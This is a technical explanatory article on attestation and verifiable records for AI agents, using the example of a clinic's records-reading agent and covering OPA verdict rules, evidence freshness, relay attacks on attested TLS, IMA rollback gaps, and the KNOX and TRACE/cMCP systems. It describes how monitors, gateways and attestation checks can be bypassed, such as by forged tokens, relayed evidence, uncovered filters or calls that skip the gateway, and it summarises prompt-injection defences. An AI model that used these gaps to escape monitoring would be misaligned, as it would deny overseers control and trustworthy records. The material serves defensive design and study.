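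Suppose an attacker writes a token with an affirming status and signs it with their own key. The signature check returns false, but the rule still decodes the token and finds the status it expects. The result has "verified" set to false and "appraisal-status" set to true. A program that reads only "appraisal-status" would accept the forged token, and the field's name gives a programmer little reason to check "verified" as well. The clinic's rule makes the signature check a required condition, so when the check returns false, evaluation ends and `allow` remains false.

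The example also takes the list of trusted verifiers from `input`, the part of OPA's data that arrives with each request. This is safe only if a trusted program assembles the input. If the records system passed the agent's request to OPA unchanged, the agent could add its own key to the list and sign a forged token that would pass the signature check. The clinic's rule instead reads the keys from `data`, which the clinic loads into OPA separately from any request.

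Anyone who runs the draft's example exactly as printed won't see these problems, because its sample token uses an older field name, "ear.status", while the rule reads "ear_status". The lookup is undefined, so the rule produces no result instead of the object printed in the draft. A program that calls such a rule has to treat a missing result as a refusal, which is why the clinic's rule has an explicit default of false.

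A finished security section could warn against these mistakes. Until there is one, the clinic should test its rule with bad tokens as well as good ones. Useful test cases would include a forged signature, an expired token, a missing category, a value of 0 and a negative warning value.

### Logging a verdict or withholding a key

A correct decision still has to take effect. Suppose the GPU's firmware has no known flaw in the morning, and the agent is reading one file a minute. At 14:05 the verifier's owner learns of a flaw, and from then on the verifier returns a warning verdict for the GPU.

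If the clinic only logs verdicts, the agent keeps reading files. A staff member who checks the log at 17:05 finds that the agent has read about 180 files since the warning. The log helps staff work out which patients to inform, but only after the agent has read their files.

If the records system applies the rule to each request, access ends when the current EAR expires. With a one-hour lifetime, that could be as late as 15:05, after about 60 more files. With a ten-minute lifetime, it would be 14:15 at the latest, after about ten. Shorter lifetimes give the verifier more work and mean that a verifier outage stops the agent sooner. Doctors can still open the files themselves, so the clinic can probably tolerate an interruption.

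The records system's check works only if every request passes through it, and an administrator who can switch it off or copy the database can bypass it. The clinic can protect the files by encrypting them and keeping the key in a separate key service, which releases it only after a favourable verdict. Anyone who copies the database then gets only encrypted files.

NVIDIA's reference design for AI data centres, described earlier, uses a key broker in this way to protect the model. Amazon's key service, AWS KMS, does something similar for Nitro Enclaves. The key's owner sets conditions on individual registers, such as a particular value for PCR0. An enclave that asks to use the key sends its attestation document, which contains a public key. KMS checks the registers against the conditions and encrypts its response to that public key, so the parent instance that relays the response can't read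 it.

KMS conditions work well inside AWS, but they don't use a common format for verdicts, so a clinic that moves to another cloud has to write new ones. A condition on PCR0, for example, can't be applied to a TDX server. A key broker that accepts EARs could use the same rule about hardware and executables for both clouds. It would also need a public key that belongs to the attested machine. Veraison's extension to EAR lets the verifier include the public half of a key that it has confirmed through attestation.

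A released key is hard to take back. If the key service released the key to the agent's virtual machine at 9:00, the agent still holds it at 14:05, and the warning doesn't affect the agent's access to files it can already reach. To cut off that access, the clinic would have to encrypt the files with a new key or shut down the virtual machine.

A short-lived credential may therefore be better for the patient files. The records system could require a credential that lasts ten minutes, and the issuing service could require a current verdict each time. After the warning at 14:05, the agent's last credential would expire by 14:15.

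| Use of the verdict | After the warning at 14:05 | Who could bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The agent continues until a person intervenes | No bypass needed |
| Check on each request, with a ten-minute EAR | Access ends by 14:15 | Anyone who controls the records system |
| Key released once at 9:00 | The agent keeps the key | Whoever controls the key service |
| Credential that lasts ten minutes | Access ends by 14:15 | Whoever controls the issuer or the records system |

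The clinic could also combine encryption with repeated checks by keeping the key inside the key service, which would decrypt each file only after checking for a current verdict. An agent without a current verdict could read only the files it had already received, and a stolen database would still be unreadable. However, every letter would depend on the key service being available, and whoever ran the service could see every key and every request.

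## Tying evidence to a time and a connection

The clinic rejects expired verdicts under its rule, but an unexpired verdict may rest on old evidence, or on evidence from a different server than the one that receives the patient files. The clinic has to rule out both possibilities.

Freshness is the assurance that evidence describes the machine's current state and is not a replay of an old report. For a verdict to be fresh, RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) also requires the verifier to have used its latest policy, endorsements and reference values. A verdict from 9:00 can be out of date at 9:05 because the server has changed or because the verifier's owner has learned of a flaw in the server's firmware.

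### Three ways to date a report

RFC 9334 compares three ways to establish when a machine signed its evidence. The random number in the earlier examples is a nonce, which is unpredictable and which the verifier uses only once. A report that contains the nonce must be newer than the nonce. In Sokolov's experiment, a replayed quote failed as soon as the verifier issued a new nonce. Nonces have to be unpredictable because an operator who could guess next week's values could collect signed reports now and alter the server afterwards. With this method, the machine needs no clock, but each report takes an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it has sent.

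A machine can instead sign the current time together with its measurements. One message is then enough, but the clock must be trustworthy, and many TEEs can read only a clock outside the protected area. If the host sets that clock an hour ahead, evidence produced at 9:00 is stamped 10:00.

The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor sends the same value to all machines and verifiers at intervals, and each machine includes the latest value in its evidence. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier only has to remember the last few values, however many machines it checks. IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), a draft standard, calls the distributor an Epoch Bell. The main weakness is that an attacker who holds back new values from a verifier can get it to accept evidence from before the attacker compromised the machine. Signing the values stops an attacker from forging them but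 not from delaying them.

All three methods show when a report was signed more reliably than when its measurements were taken. A nonce from Friday can appear in the same report as a bootloader measurement from Monday. This gap is harmless for the bootloader, which can't change without a restart, but it matters for a setting that software can change at any time. RFC 9334 makes the signer responsible for ensuring that such values are still correct.

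### Two nonces in one verdict

An EAR's issue and expiry times don't show how old the evidence is. Fossati and colleagues therefore allow two kinds of nonce. One is at the top of the EAR and comes from whoever requested the verdict. The other is in the entry for each part of the machine and comes from that part's evidence.

For example, the clinic sends nonce A to the server at 9:00, and the server includes it in its evidence. At 9:50 the clinic sends nonce B to the verifier and asks for a new verdict on the stored evidence. The resulting EAR has B at the top and A in the entries for the processor and GPU. The clinic can conclude that the verifier issued the verdict after 9:50, so the verdict should reflect flaws known by then. The evidence shows only that the server was in an approved state at some point after 9:00. If the EAR contained only B, the clinic might think the server had produced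 the evidence after 9:50 too.

Microsoft's toolkit for governing AI agents also keeps a separate nonce for freshness. When a caller asks for fresh evidence, the toolkit ignores any stored result from an earlier check.

### Accepted for ninety minutes

A machine can change immediately after it signs its evidence, no matter how the report is dated. Time limits shorten the gap between checking the machine and relying on the result, but they don't eliminate it.

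Suppose the verifier accepts evidence up to 60 minutes old and its verdicts are valid for 30 minutes. The server signs its evidence at 9:00, and moments later someone replaces the model program. The operator submits the evidence at 10:00, just within the limit, and receives a verdict that is valid until 10:30. The clinic has then accepted an altered server for almost 90 minutes, during which the agent could read about 90 files. In general,

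longest acceptance after a change = maximum age of the evidence + lifetime of the verdict

This holds only if the clinic checks the verdict on every request. If the records system checks it only once, when a connection opens, and the connection stays open for eight hours, the altered server could receive files for up to nine and a half hours. An error in the machine's clock can lengthen the period further. If the clock runs five minutes fast, evidence that is 65 minutes old passes a 60-minute limit.

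Shorter limits require more reports and more verdicts. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) gives preliminary measurements that Markus Rudy made with Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Opening a connection and producing evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 milliseconds on Intel TDX. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds, apparently because of requests to remote services. Keeping local copies of the data could reduce these requests.

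The table shows the workload for a server that always needs a valid verdict and sends new evidence only when the old evidence becomes unusable.

| Maximum age of evidence | Lifetime of verdict | Longest acceptance after a change | Reports per day | Verdicts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 16 | 48 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 96 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 720 | 1,440 |

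At Rudy's speeds, producing evidence under the limits in the last row would take a TDX server about 12 minutes a day. With 10,000 such servers, the verifier would have about 57 checks in progress at any moment, compared with two under the limits in the first row. A one-minute verifier outage would also stop every server under these limits. The clinic has one agent and handles one file a minute, so it could request new evidence for every file, adding roughly 1.4 seconds to each letter, but a busy chat service probably couldn't request evidence that often.

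These figures don't include the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If a server runs for 30 days after a single check, the evidence is up to 30 days old. The encryption keeps working, but the verifier gets no new information about the GPU's firmware or configuration, or about programs the virtual machine loads later. If NVIDIA's customers learn of a firmware flaw on the second day, a verifier that never repeats the check won't reassess the running server.

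### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Short time limits don't help if the evidence describes a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. Suppose the clinic's records system opens an encrypted connection to the agent's server before it sends a patient's file. An attacker redirects the connection to their own machine and presents a stolen certificate for the server's name. When the records system sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the genuine server and passes the signed report back. The signature, nonce and measurements are correct, but the file goes to the attacker.

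Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. The attacker can read the data, forward it to the genuine service and return the genuine answer, so the client notices nothing unusual. Sardar's (2026) slides on the same problem use an AI agent as the server and show why including the client's nonce in the evidence is not enough.

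The server can prevent this through the caller's data field in its report, here AMD's REPORT_DATA:

REPORT_DATA = H( nonce ‖ public key of the connection )

The records system calculates a hash in the same way, from the nonce it sent and the key at the other end of its connection, and compares it with the hash in the evidence. If the attacker uses their own key, the hashes differ and the records system sends nothing. If the attacker forwards the genuine server's key, the hashes match, but the attacker can't read the file because the private key is inside the genuine server. This link between the evidence and the connection is called a binding.

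A binding also limits what an operator can do with an unexpired verdict. Without one, an operator could get a verdict for the approved program, restart the server with an altered program and keep using the verdict until it expires. If the approved software creates the private key at start-up and keeps it only in protected memory, the restart destroys the key, so the altered program can't use a verdict that names it. However, a change that doesn't require a restart leaves the key in place.

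The binding fails if someone copies the private key. Some designs use the long-lived key from the service's ordinary certificate, so a thief who finds it in a backup can impersonate the server repeatedly. Gu and colleagues note that Apple's Private Cloud Compute replaces its keys periodically, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. Their system, TLSLatch, uses a new key for every connection.

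TLSLatch relies on the key exchange in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. The client picks a secret x and sends gˣ, the server picks a secret y and sends gʸ, and both then calculate gˣʸ and derive the encryption keys from it. TLSLatch puts a hash of gʸ into the server's evidence and holds back the client's data until the evidence passes the check. Stealing the certificate key no longer helps an attacker, who would need y. Gu and colleagues prove this assuming that the server's approved software keeps y inside the confidential virtual machine. In their tests, 1 KB requests took 57% to 66% less time with TLSLatch than with a system that encrypts the data twice.

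*PRA-TLS* (2026) checks for relaying in another way. A TEE on the machine that receives the request encrypts the nonce with a key that only a TEE on the same machine can derive. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different machine, that machine cannot decrypt the nonce.

### Attestation during or after the TLS handshake

Attested TLS is the general name for protocols that bind attestation to a TLS connection. The IETF has set up a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport, for such protocols. Its participants disagree about whether the evidence should be sent during or after the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

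IETF's *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026) proposes sending the evidence during the handshake. Another proposal to the IETF sends it afterwards, in authentication messages bound to the connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used a formal analysis tool to examine seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) reports that relay attacks are possible against all seven, including a combination of a nonce and the server's public key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) gives a more favourable assessment of bindings to the server's certificate, because an attacker would need a private key from inside the protected hardware. It assumes that getting this key takes a physical attack, whereas Sardar and colleagues assume that the key may leak in other ways, for instance if a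 faulty random number generator made it predictable. They therefore argue that the binding must include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. TLSLatch binds only a public value, so it depends on y staying secret.

The draft by Sardar and colleagues argues for one side and does not represent the working group's consensus. But some affected developers have acknowledged the attacks, and in September 2026 one company, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. The findings are good evidence that developers have often got these bindings wrong, but weaker evidence that a secure binding during the handshake is impossible.

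Attestation after the handshake is useful for long connections because the client can repeat it without reconnecting. It could request new evidence every ten minutes, for example, whereas with TLSLatch, later requests on an open connection rely on the first check. However, the application, or a proxy in front of it, must hold back data until the first check succeeds. Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of the working group's chairs, cautioned in a personal capacity that a delay after the connection opens may disrupt real-time applications more than a slower handshake.

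### Measuring files after launch

Repeated attestation reveals a change only if the evidence covers what changed, and launch measurements stay the same while the server runs. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* notes that two groups of containers (separately packaged programs) on one virtual machine have the same launch attestation even if they run different software.

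Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) provides continuous measurement for files, adding to the record while the machine runs. Even if Keylime requests a quote only every few minutes, a program that ran for ten seconds between two quotes still appears in the next log, as long as IMA's rules cover it. IMA does not record code that an attacker inserts directly into memory.

By default, IMA also doesn't record a file's return to an earlier version, because it keeps a table of the hashes it has recorded since start-up and doesn't record the same entry twice. The kernel patch *IMA* describes a value that changes from version 1 to version 2 and back. The log ends with version 2, so a verifier wrongly concludes that version 2 is current. A kernel developer pointed out that files have the same problem in the discussion of a related patch, *support for duplicate measurement of integrity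 critical data*.

### A server that goes back to an old version

Suppose version 1 of the clinic's model program has a security flaw that version 2 fixes. The program is not part of the launch image. The two versions have digests v1 and v2.

| Time | Event | Launch measurement | IMA log by default | IMA log with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The server starts and runs version 1 | Approved | v1 | v1 |
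| 10:00 | The operator installs and runs version 2 | Unchanged | v1, v2 | v1, v2 |
| 14:00 | An intruder restores and runs version 1 | Unchanged | v1, v2 | v1, v2, v1 |

Ignoring other files, the register holds R = H( H(0 ‖ v1) ‖ v2 ) from 10:00 onwards under the default setting. A quote at 14:05 can have a fresh nonce, a correct binding and a log that matches the register, and the verifier would still conclude that the server runs version 2. If IMA records repeats, the register changes to H(R ‖ v1) at 14:00 and the log shows the rollback. But the clinic with the 90-minute limit might not find out until 15:30 if the server signed its previous evidence just before 14:00.

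The kernel records repeats only if it was built with an option that is off by default. In *ima_selinux.sh*, a discussion of a kernel test, Vorel (2026) shows that this default still affected testing in August 2026. The test needs a repeated record, and a proposed fix would have reported a pass when the option was off. Vorel, who reviewed the fix, preferred to report that the test had not run. The option also makes logs longer, because the kernel may record an unchanged file again after dropping it from its cache. A repeated entry alone therefore doesn't indicate a rollback, so the verifier has to look for an old version that follows a newer one.

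If the clinic's verifier removed version 1 from its reference values at 10:00, even the updated server would fail the check, because its log still contains the legitimate entry from 8:00. The operator can avoid this by fully restarting the server after the update. IMA then starts with an empty table, the new log contains only version 2, and the verifier can remove version 1 from its reference values. If an intruder later restores version 1, IMA records it as a new entry and the next check fails, even with the default setting. The restart briefly interrupts the agent, and the server has to pass attestation again before it receives any keys.

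## Signed records of what an AI agent did

The clinic's rule determines whether the agent may read a file now. If a patient asks three months later who read her file and why, the clinic needs a record that an outsider can check. Sokolov calls such a record an action evidence package. For each action, it contains an identifier, the person or credential that authorised the action, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, writes and signs the package.

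### A log signed by the software that wrote it

Suppose the agent reads three files and the runtime links the three log entries in a hash chain, which works like a TPM register:

h₁ = H(0 ‖ entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

The runtime signs h₃. If an intruder deletes entry 2 from the stored log, the recalculated chain no longer ends at h₃ and the auditor notices. But an operator who controls the runtime can also use its signing key, and so can delete entry 2, calculate a new chain from entries 1 and 3, and sign the result. An auditor who first sees the log after this change finds nothing wrong.

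The clinic could send each new hash to the auditor as soon as the runtime produces it. The operator could then no longer rewrite old entries undetected, because the auditor would hold the original hashes. This doesn't help if the log was false from the start. An operator could install a runtime that never records files read at night, and its log would still be consistent. Only evidence from outside the runtime can rule this out. Sokolov compares the log to an aircraft crew's own log, and attestation to the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

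### Committing a hardware report to a record

The caller's data field in a hardware report can link the report to a record, much as it links a report to a connection. On a TPM, the field is the qualifying data, and the runtime could fill it with

qualifying data = H( H(outcome) ‖ verifier's nonce )

If someone changes the outcome later, its hash no longer matches the signed quote. Sokolov calls this output binding.

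Sokolov tried the scheme on one workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up extended registers 0 to 3, using a placeholder digest for a model's measurement in register 3. A short program acted as the verifier, checking the signature, the nonce and the outcome's hash, and comparing the registers with a recorded good state.

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
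| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | A different digest in register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested |
| C | The quote from case A, sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged record | A different outcome, presented with the quote from case A | Rejected |

The experiment confirms that the steps work together, but, as Sokolov acknowledges, it is weak evidence about real systems. No hardware protected the signing key, no model ran, and the record was artificial. The stand-in verifier didn't check manufacturers' certificates or read reference values in the CoRIM format. Given how hashes and signatures work, a different result would have pointed to a programming error.

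The forged record failed because the forgery came after the quote. A TPM signs whatever qualifying data the requesting program supplies, so an altered runtime could write a false outcome and then request a matching quote. The register values can reveal the alteration only if they include a measurement of the runtime. A deployment therefore has to measure the program that writes the record as well as the model.

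Case C also affects how the clinic stores its records. If an auditor sends a new nonce three months later, the old quote fails as expired even though it was originally valid. The verifier should check the quote when the agent acts, and the runtime can then store the result's identifier and hash in the record, as Sokolov proposes.

### Authorised but contested

Each action in Sokolov's scheme receives two verdicts. The first is based on the record and the clinic's policy, and can be authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete, indeterminate. The second, the platform verdict, is based on attestation and can be attested, contested or expired. The experiment produced three of the nine possible pairs, because its artificial record always led to a first verdict of authorised.

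Suppose the record shows that the agent read patient 318's file at her doctor's request, so the authorisation verdict is "authorised". But the attestation quote from the same minute contains an unknown digest for the model program, so the platform verdict is "contested". Anyone who looked only at the log would see an ordinary action. Sokolov considers this the most interesting failure because the hardware evidence contradicts the operator's account of the platform.

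The contested verdict also makes the authorisation verdict less reliable, because the clinic calculated it from a record that unknown software may have written. That software might also have read other files without recording them. The clinic should therefore isolate the server and review everything the server could reach. If the verdicts were instead "unauthorised" and "attested", the approved software would have recorded an action that lacked valid permission, and the clinic would look for a fault in its rules or in the gateway that enforces them.

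Sokolov maps an affirming result from the verifier to "attested", and a warning or contraindicated result that contradicts the reference values to "contested". This leaves some results without a term. A verifier may reach no conclusion, or it may find genuine, approved firmware with a newly discovered flaw, as on the clinic's GPU. A programmer who has only the three platform terms might record either result as "attested". Sokolov calls the mapping provisional until someone tests it on a real verifier's output.

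### Outputs that a model chooses at random

A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same request can produce a differently worded letter each time. An auditor who reruns the approved model on the recorded request may therefore get a different letter even if the record is true. Output binding ties a particular letter to a particular platform state, but it doesn't let the auditor confirm the letter by rerunning the model.

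To make that possible, the runtime would have to record the sampling settings and the exact state of the random-number generator at the start of the model's output. Recording the generator's seed instead of its state is enough only if the runtime resets the generator for each request and always uses the same algorithm.

The auditor would also need the same numerical software and hardware set-up, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can slightly change the total. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many processing units, and different set-ups may add the parts in a different order. Occasionally this changes a word in the agent's output, and every later word depends on it.

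Sokolov's experiment used a fixed outcome and didn't test any of this. He also mentions zero-knowledge proofs of a model's calculation, which let an outsider check the calculation instead of the platform.

### KNOX and the EU's regulatory sandboxes

An action evidence package documents an action but doesn't prevent it. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a system that checks each action first and records both the action and the decision. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments for testing AI systems before they reach the market. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up at least one each, but it doesn't specify the technology. Duddu and colleagues derive four requirements from the Act:

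| Requirement | Basis they cite | Mechanism in KNOX |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Sandboxes should improve compliance with the law and ensure appropriate safeguards | A list of permitted actions and a monitor that enforces it |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code | The models run in TEEs, and regulators never receive the weights |
| Attestability | The authority provides written proof of the activities and an exit report | A record of every action, covered by a hardware quote |
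| Scalability | The rules treat several linked agents as one system | The same kind of record for one agent or many |

The attestability requirement is the paper's interpretation. An inspector could write the proof and the exit report without any hardware evidence. But Article 57 also calls for countries to cooperate, and a signed record that each regulator can check for itself would make cooperation easier.

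Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and e-mail the summary to an auditor. KNOX gives the request to a planner, a model that lists the expected tool calls in order. KNOX then uses this list to create an attested policy manifest, which contains the planned calls, the privacy laws that apply, the operating-system functions the tools may use, and conditions for stopping, such as a time limit. A signature from inside the TEE ties the manifest to the user's request, so nobody can replace it with a more permissive one.

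A separate model, the executor, then carries out the plan. Only the executor reads outside material such as web pages and e-mails, where an attacker may have hidden instructions (a prompt injection). These instructions can't change the plan, because the planner has already finished. The attested reference monitor compares each tool call the executor proposes with the manifest and either allows or blocks the call.

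KNOX records each call, check and result as a node in an attested execution graph. If mᵢ is the hash of node i's contents, the chain is

cᵢ = H( cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ )

When several agents work in parallel, the graph has branches, and another hash, s, covers its shape. At the end of the run, KNOX requests one Intel TDX quote that commits to the chain's last value, to s, and to the public key that signed the individual steps. A regulator can recalculate the hashes offline, without access to the models. The regulator also checks that every permitted call matches the manifest, that every failed check led to a blocked call, and that no agent's branch is missing.

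The single quote has a drawback. If the machine crashes or the host shuts it down during a run, KNOX loses the record held in memory, including any unfinished attestations. An operator who disliked how a test was going could stop the virtual machine before it produced the quote. But KNOX attests the manifest before the run starts, so a regulator who received each manifest immediately could notice that one had no matching graph and ask why.

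### Exact checks and a language-model judge

Three of KNOX's four kinds of rule are exact. The monitor compares the hash of a proposed tool call with the hash of the planned one, looks up operating-system functions in a list, and tests whether a stopping condition holds. These tests cannot decide whether a disclosure breaks the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health records, so KNOX uses a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the fourth kind. The model is given a description of the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the grounds for sending it. These details can determine whether a disclosure is legal. For example, a hospital may be allowed to send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company.

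Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 flows, which are short test cases such as reading a record and sending it to someone outside. They wrote ten for each of 40 sets of tools from InjecAgent, an existing prompt-injection benchmark. Each kind of exact rule had 200 flows to block and 200 to allow, and the privacy laws had 75 of each. Three models served as the executor.

| Rule | Decided by | Correctly blocked | Correctly allowed |
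|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls match the plan | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted operating-system functions | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping conditions | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law, Llama-3.1-8B as executor | Judge model | 100% | 96% |
| Privacy law, Gemma-3-12B as executor | Judge model | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Privacy law, Ministral-3-14B as executor | Judge model | 100% | 90% |

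The perfect scores for the exact rules are expected because two different tool calls practically never have the same hash. The scores show that the monitor works correctly, but not that the plans were good, since the monitor allows a harmful call if the planner lists it.

Exact rules also block harmless changes. An agent that finds nothing under "Smith" can't search for "Smyth" unless that search was in the plan. Duddu and colleagues accept this because a sandbox is for testing, and regulators can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. A high share could mean the agent is easily misled, or only that its tasks are hard to plan in advance, so regulators would have to examine the blocked actions. A company using KNOX in daily operation would probably find the interruptions harder to accept.

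With Gemma as executor, the judge let through almost one in five unlawful disclosures, so the paper's conclusion that the monitor "prevents any deviation across all models and workloads" is too strong. The judge was the same model throughout, so the difference must come from what the executors did. The scores count only flows in which the executor sent protected data, and the three executors may have sent it in different cases. The test cases were also fairly simple, because the lawful and unlawful versions differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and whether the person had consented.

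KNOX's signatures show which judge answered, what description it received and what it replied. A valid signature doesn't mean the answer is right, but a regulator who doubts an answer can test the same judge on other cases.

Producing the evidence took 18 to 53 milliseconds per run, for runs lasting 2.8 to 231 seconds, and never added more than 0.7% to the running time. With all four kinds of rule switched on, it added at most 0.42%. These figures exclude the time the judge model needs to reach its decisions, which is likely to matter far more. They also exclude hashing the model weights once at the beginning and the general slowdown from running in a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

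The tools in the test returned placeholder responses, so no agent dealt with a real mailbox or shop. The code is planned for release when the paper is formally published, and until then others can't easily repeat the test.

### Filters that the quote doesn't cover

The monitor detects that the agent has called a tool, but not what the tool does internally, so it could miss a faulty or compromised tool opening files or network connections. The tool needs system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to open them, so KNOX also uses filters in the Linux kernel. One limits which system calls the executor can make, and another limits which files it can reach. Resource limits cap the number of processes and the size of files. If no tool in the plan needs the network, the filters block network connections.

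In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74%. It stopped every violation visible as a tool call, but only 48% of those that happened inside a tool. With the filters, KNOX stopped all of them.

The quote doesn't show that the filters were in place, as Duddu and colleagues admit. The TDX registers cover the software the virtual machine started with, but KNOX creates new filters for each request. The signed evidence includes the manifest, which lists what the filters should permit, but no register records the filters KNOX installed. If the launch image contains KNOX's own code, a regulator can read that code and infer that it installs the filters, but the quote would look the same if a bug made the installation fail.

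This affects the 26 cases out of 100 that only the filters stopped. Duddu and colleagues suggest, as future work, extending a run-time register with the filters KNOX applies. Until KNOX measures the filters, a verifier can confirm only that the manifest contained a ban on network access, although they write elsewhere that a verifier can confirm that the kernel enforced the ban.

### The TRACE record

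KNOX uses its own record format, so a regulator would need separate software to read another system's records. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, proposes a common format. The specification is a developer preview, so the format may still change. It combines existing standards, including the token format from RFC 9711 and the verifier's verdict from EAR, in one record. The sample record describes a payments agent that uses a Claude model, runs on AMD SEV-SNP and has made three tool calls.

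AgenTrust describes each field as independently verifiable. Whether that is so depends on where the value comes from:

| Field | Content in the sample | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | Name and version of the format | The agent's runtime |
| `iat` | Time of issue | The agent's runtime |
| `subject` | The agent's name | The agent's runtime, using the operator's identity system |
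| `model`: `provider`, `model_id`, `version`, `weights_digest` | The model and a hash of its weights | The agent's runtime |
| `runtime`: `platform`, `measurement` | AMD SEV-SNP and a launch measurement | The chip |
| `runtime`: `rim_uri` | An address at AMD for checking the report | The agent's runtime |
| `policy`: `bundle_hash`, `enforcement_mode`, `version` | A hash of the rules, the setting "enforce" and a version number | The agent's runtime |
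| `data_class` | "confidential" | The agent's runtime |
| `tool_transcript`: `hash`, `call_count` | A hash of the tool calls and their number | The agent's runtime |
| `build_provenance`: `slsa_level`, `builder`, `digest` | How the software was built, by which service, and its hash | The build system |
| `appraisal`: `status`, `verifier`, `policy_ref` | "affirming", with addresses for the verifier and its policy | The verifier |
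| `transparency` | The address of an entry in a public log | The log's operator |
| `cnf` | The public key for checking signatures | The agent's runtime |

The sample has 24 values, counting the key as one. Two come from the chip, three from the verifier, three from the build system and one from the log. The other fifteen come from the agent's runtime, and they include nearly everything an auditor would want to know about the agent's actions.

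The runtime can bind some of these fifteen values, such as the policy hash and the public key, to a hardware report. An auditor can then rely on them as far as the measured software is trustworthy. An auditor who relies on `data_class` must also trust whoever decided whether the data are confidential, because even trustworthy software can only pass on that decision.

The sample also gives the chip's measurement without the signed hardware report, and the verdict "affirming" without the verifier's signed result. An auditor needs both signed documents because an altered runtime could write any measurement and any verdict into these fields.

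Small errors in the sample show why the source of each value matters. The time in `iat` falls on 23 June 2025, but the log entry's address contains the date 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip, but a program that checked only the format would accept it. The sample also includes a hash of a Claude model's weights, which a customer can't calculate because Anthropic doesn't release the weights.

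### Confidential MCP and Agent Manifest

Confidential MCP (cMCP) is the main software that produces TRACE records. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for agents to find and use tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in step where a policy engine checks a call before it runs. cMCP adds this step with a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), the gateway can run inside a TEE. It checks each call against rules in the policy language Cedar, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it. At the end of a session, the gateway signs a record of the tools used and the decisions made.

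When the gateway starts, it hashes its code, rules and settings, and on AMD and Intel machines it puts the result in the attestation report's data field. Because software fills that field, the auditor also has to compare the chip's launch measurement with that of an image known to start the genuine gateway. AgenTrust's documented verification command has options for the approved hash of the rules and the maximum age of the record, but not for an expected launch measurement, so the auditor may have to make this comparison separately.

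The June package page, *cMCP* (2026), stated that no code runs before the gateway measures its rules. That can't be literally true, because the gateway's own code takes the measurement. The newer documentation says only that the gateway takes the measurement before it handles any tool call.

Several settings change what a record is worth:

- In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it through. In "silent" mode, it neither logs nor blocks.
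- In software mode, which is meant for trying the program out, the record has a signature but no hardware evidence.
- The automatic setting looks for a TPM before it looks for SEV-SNP or TDX, except on Azure's confidential machines. A server with both may therefore use the TPM, which AgenTrust rates as medium assurance instead of high.
- By default, the gateway treats its attestation as fresh for 24 hours. At one file a minute, the clinic's agent could read 1,440 files on the strength of one report.

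A record covers only what passes through the gateway. Siddique (2026), who leads the project, explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the record shows which tools the agent called, which rules the gateway had loaded and how the gateway decided each call. The record doesn't cover the server that runs the tool, so it can't show whether a database returned the right file. It also omits any calls that bypass the gateway. Siddique adds that attestation can show which policy was in force but not whether it was the right policy.

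Since MCP changed in July 2026, any server in a group can handle any request, so a session's requests may be spread across several servers. Siddique therefore argues that evidence should accompany each call. cMCP can produce a record for every call, but by default it still produces one per session.

Agent Manifest, a related project, describes the agent before it starts work. AgenTrust's *Agent Manifest SDK* ties together ten items that define an agent at deployment, and OPAQUE, the company behind these projects, says organisations can use it to verify what an agent may access and who approved it. An auditor could compare a TRACE record with the manifest to check whether the agent that acted was the approved one. The software is at an early stage, and PyPI's *Recent updates for agent-manifest* (2026) lists an alpha version from 4 June.

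### Who developed TRACE and who uses it

On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation. According to the announcement, OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates developed TRACE together, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) names OPAQUE as the developer and the other four as supporters.

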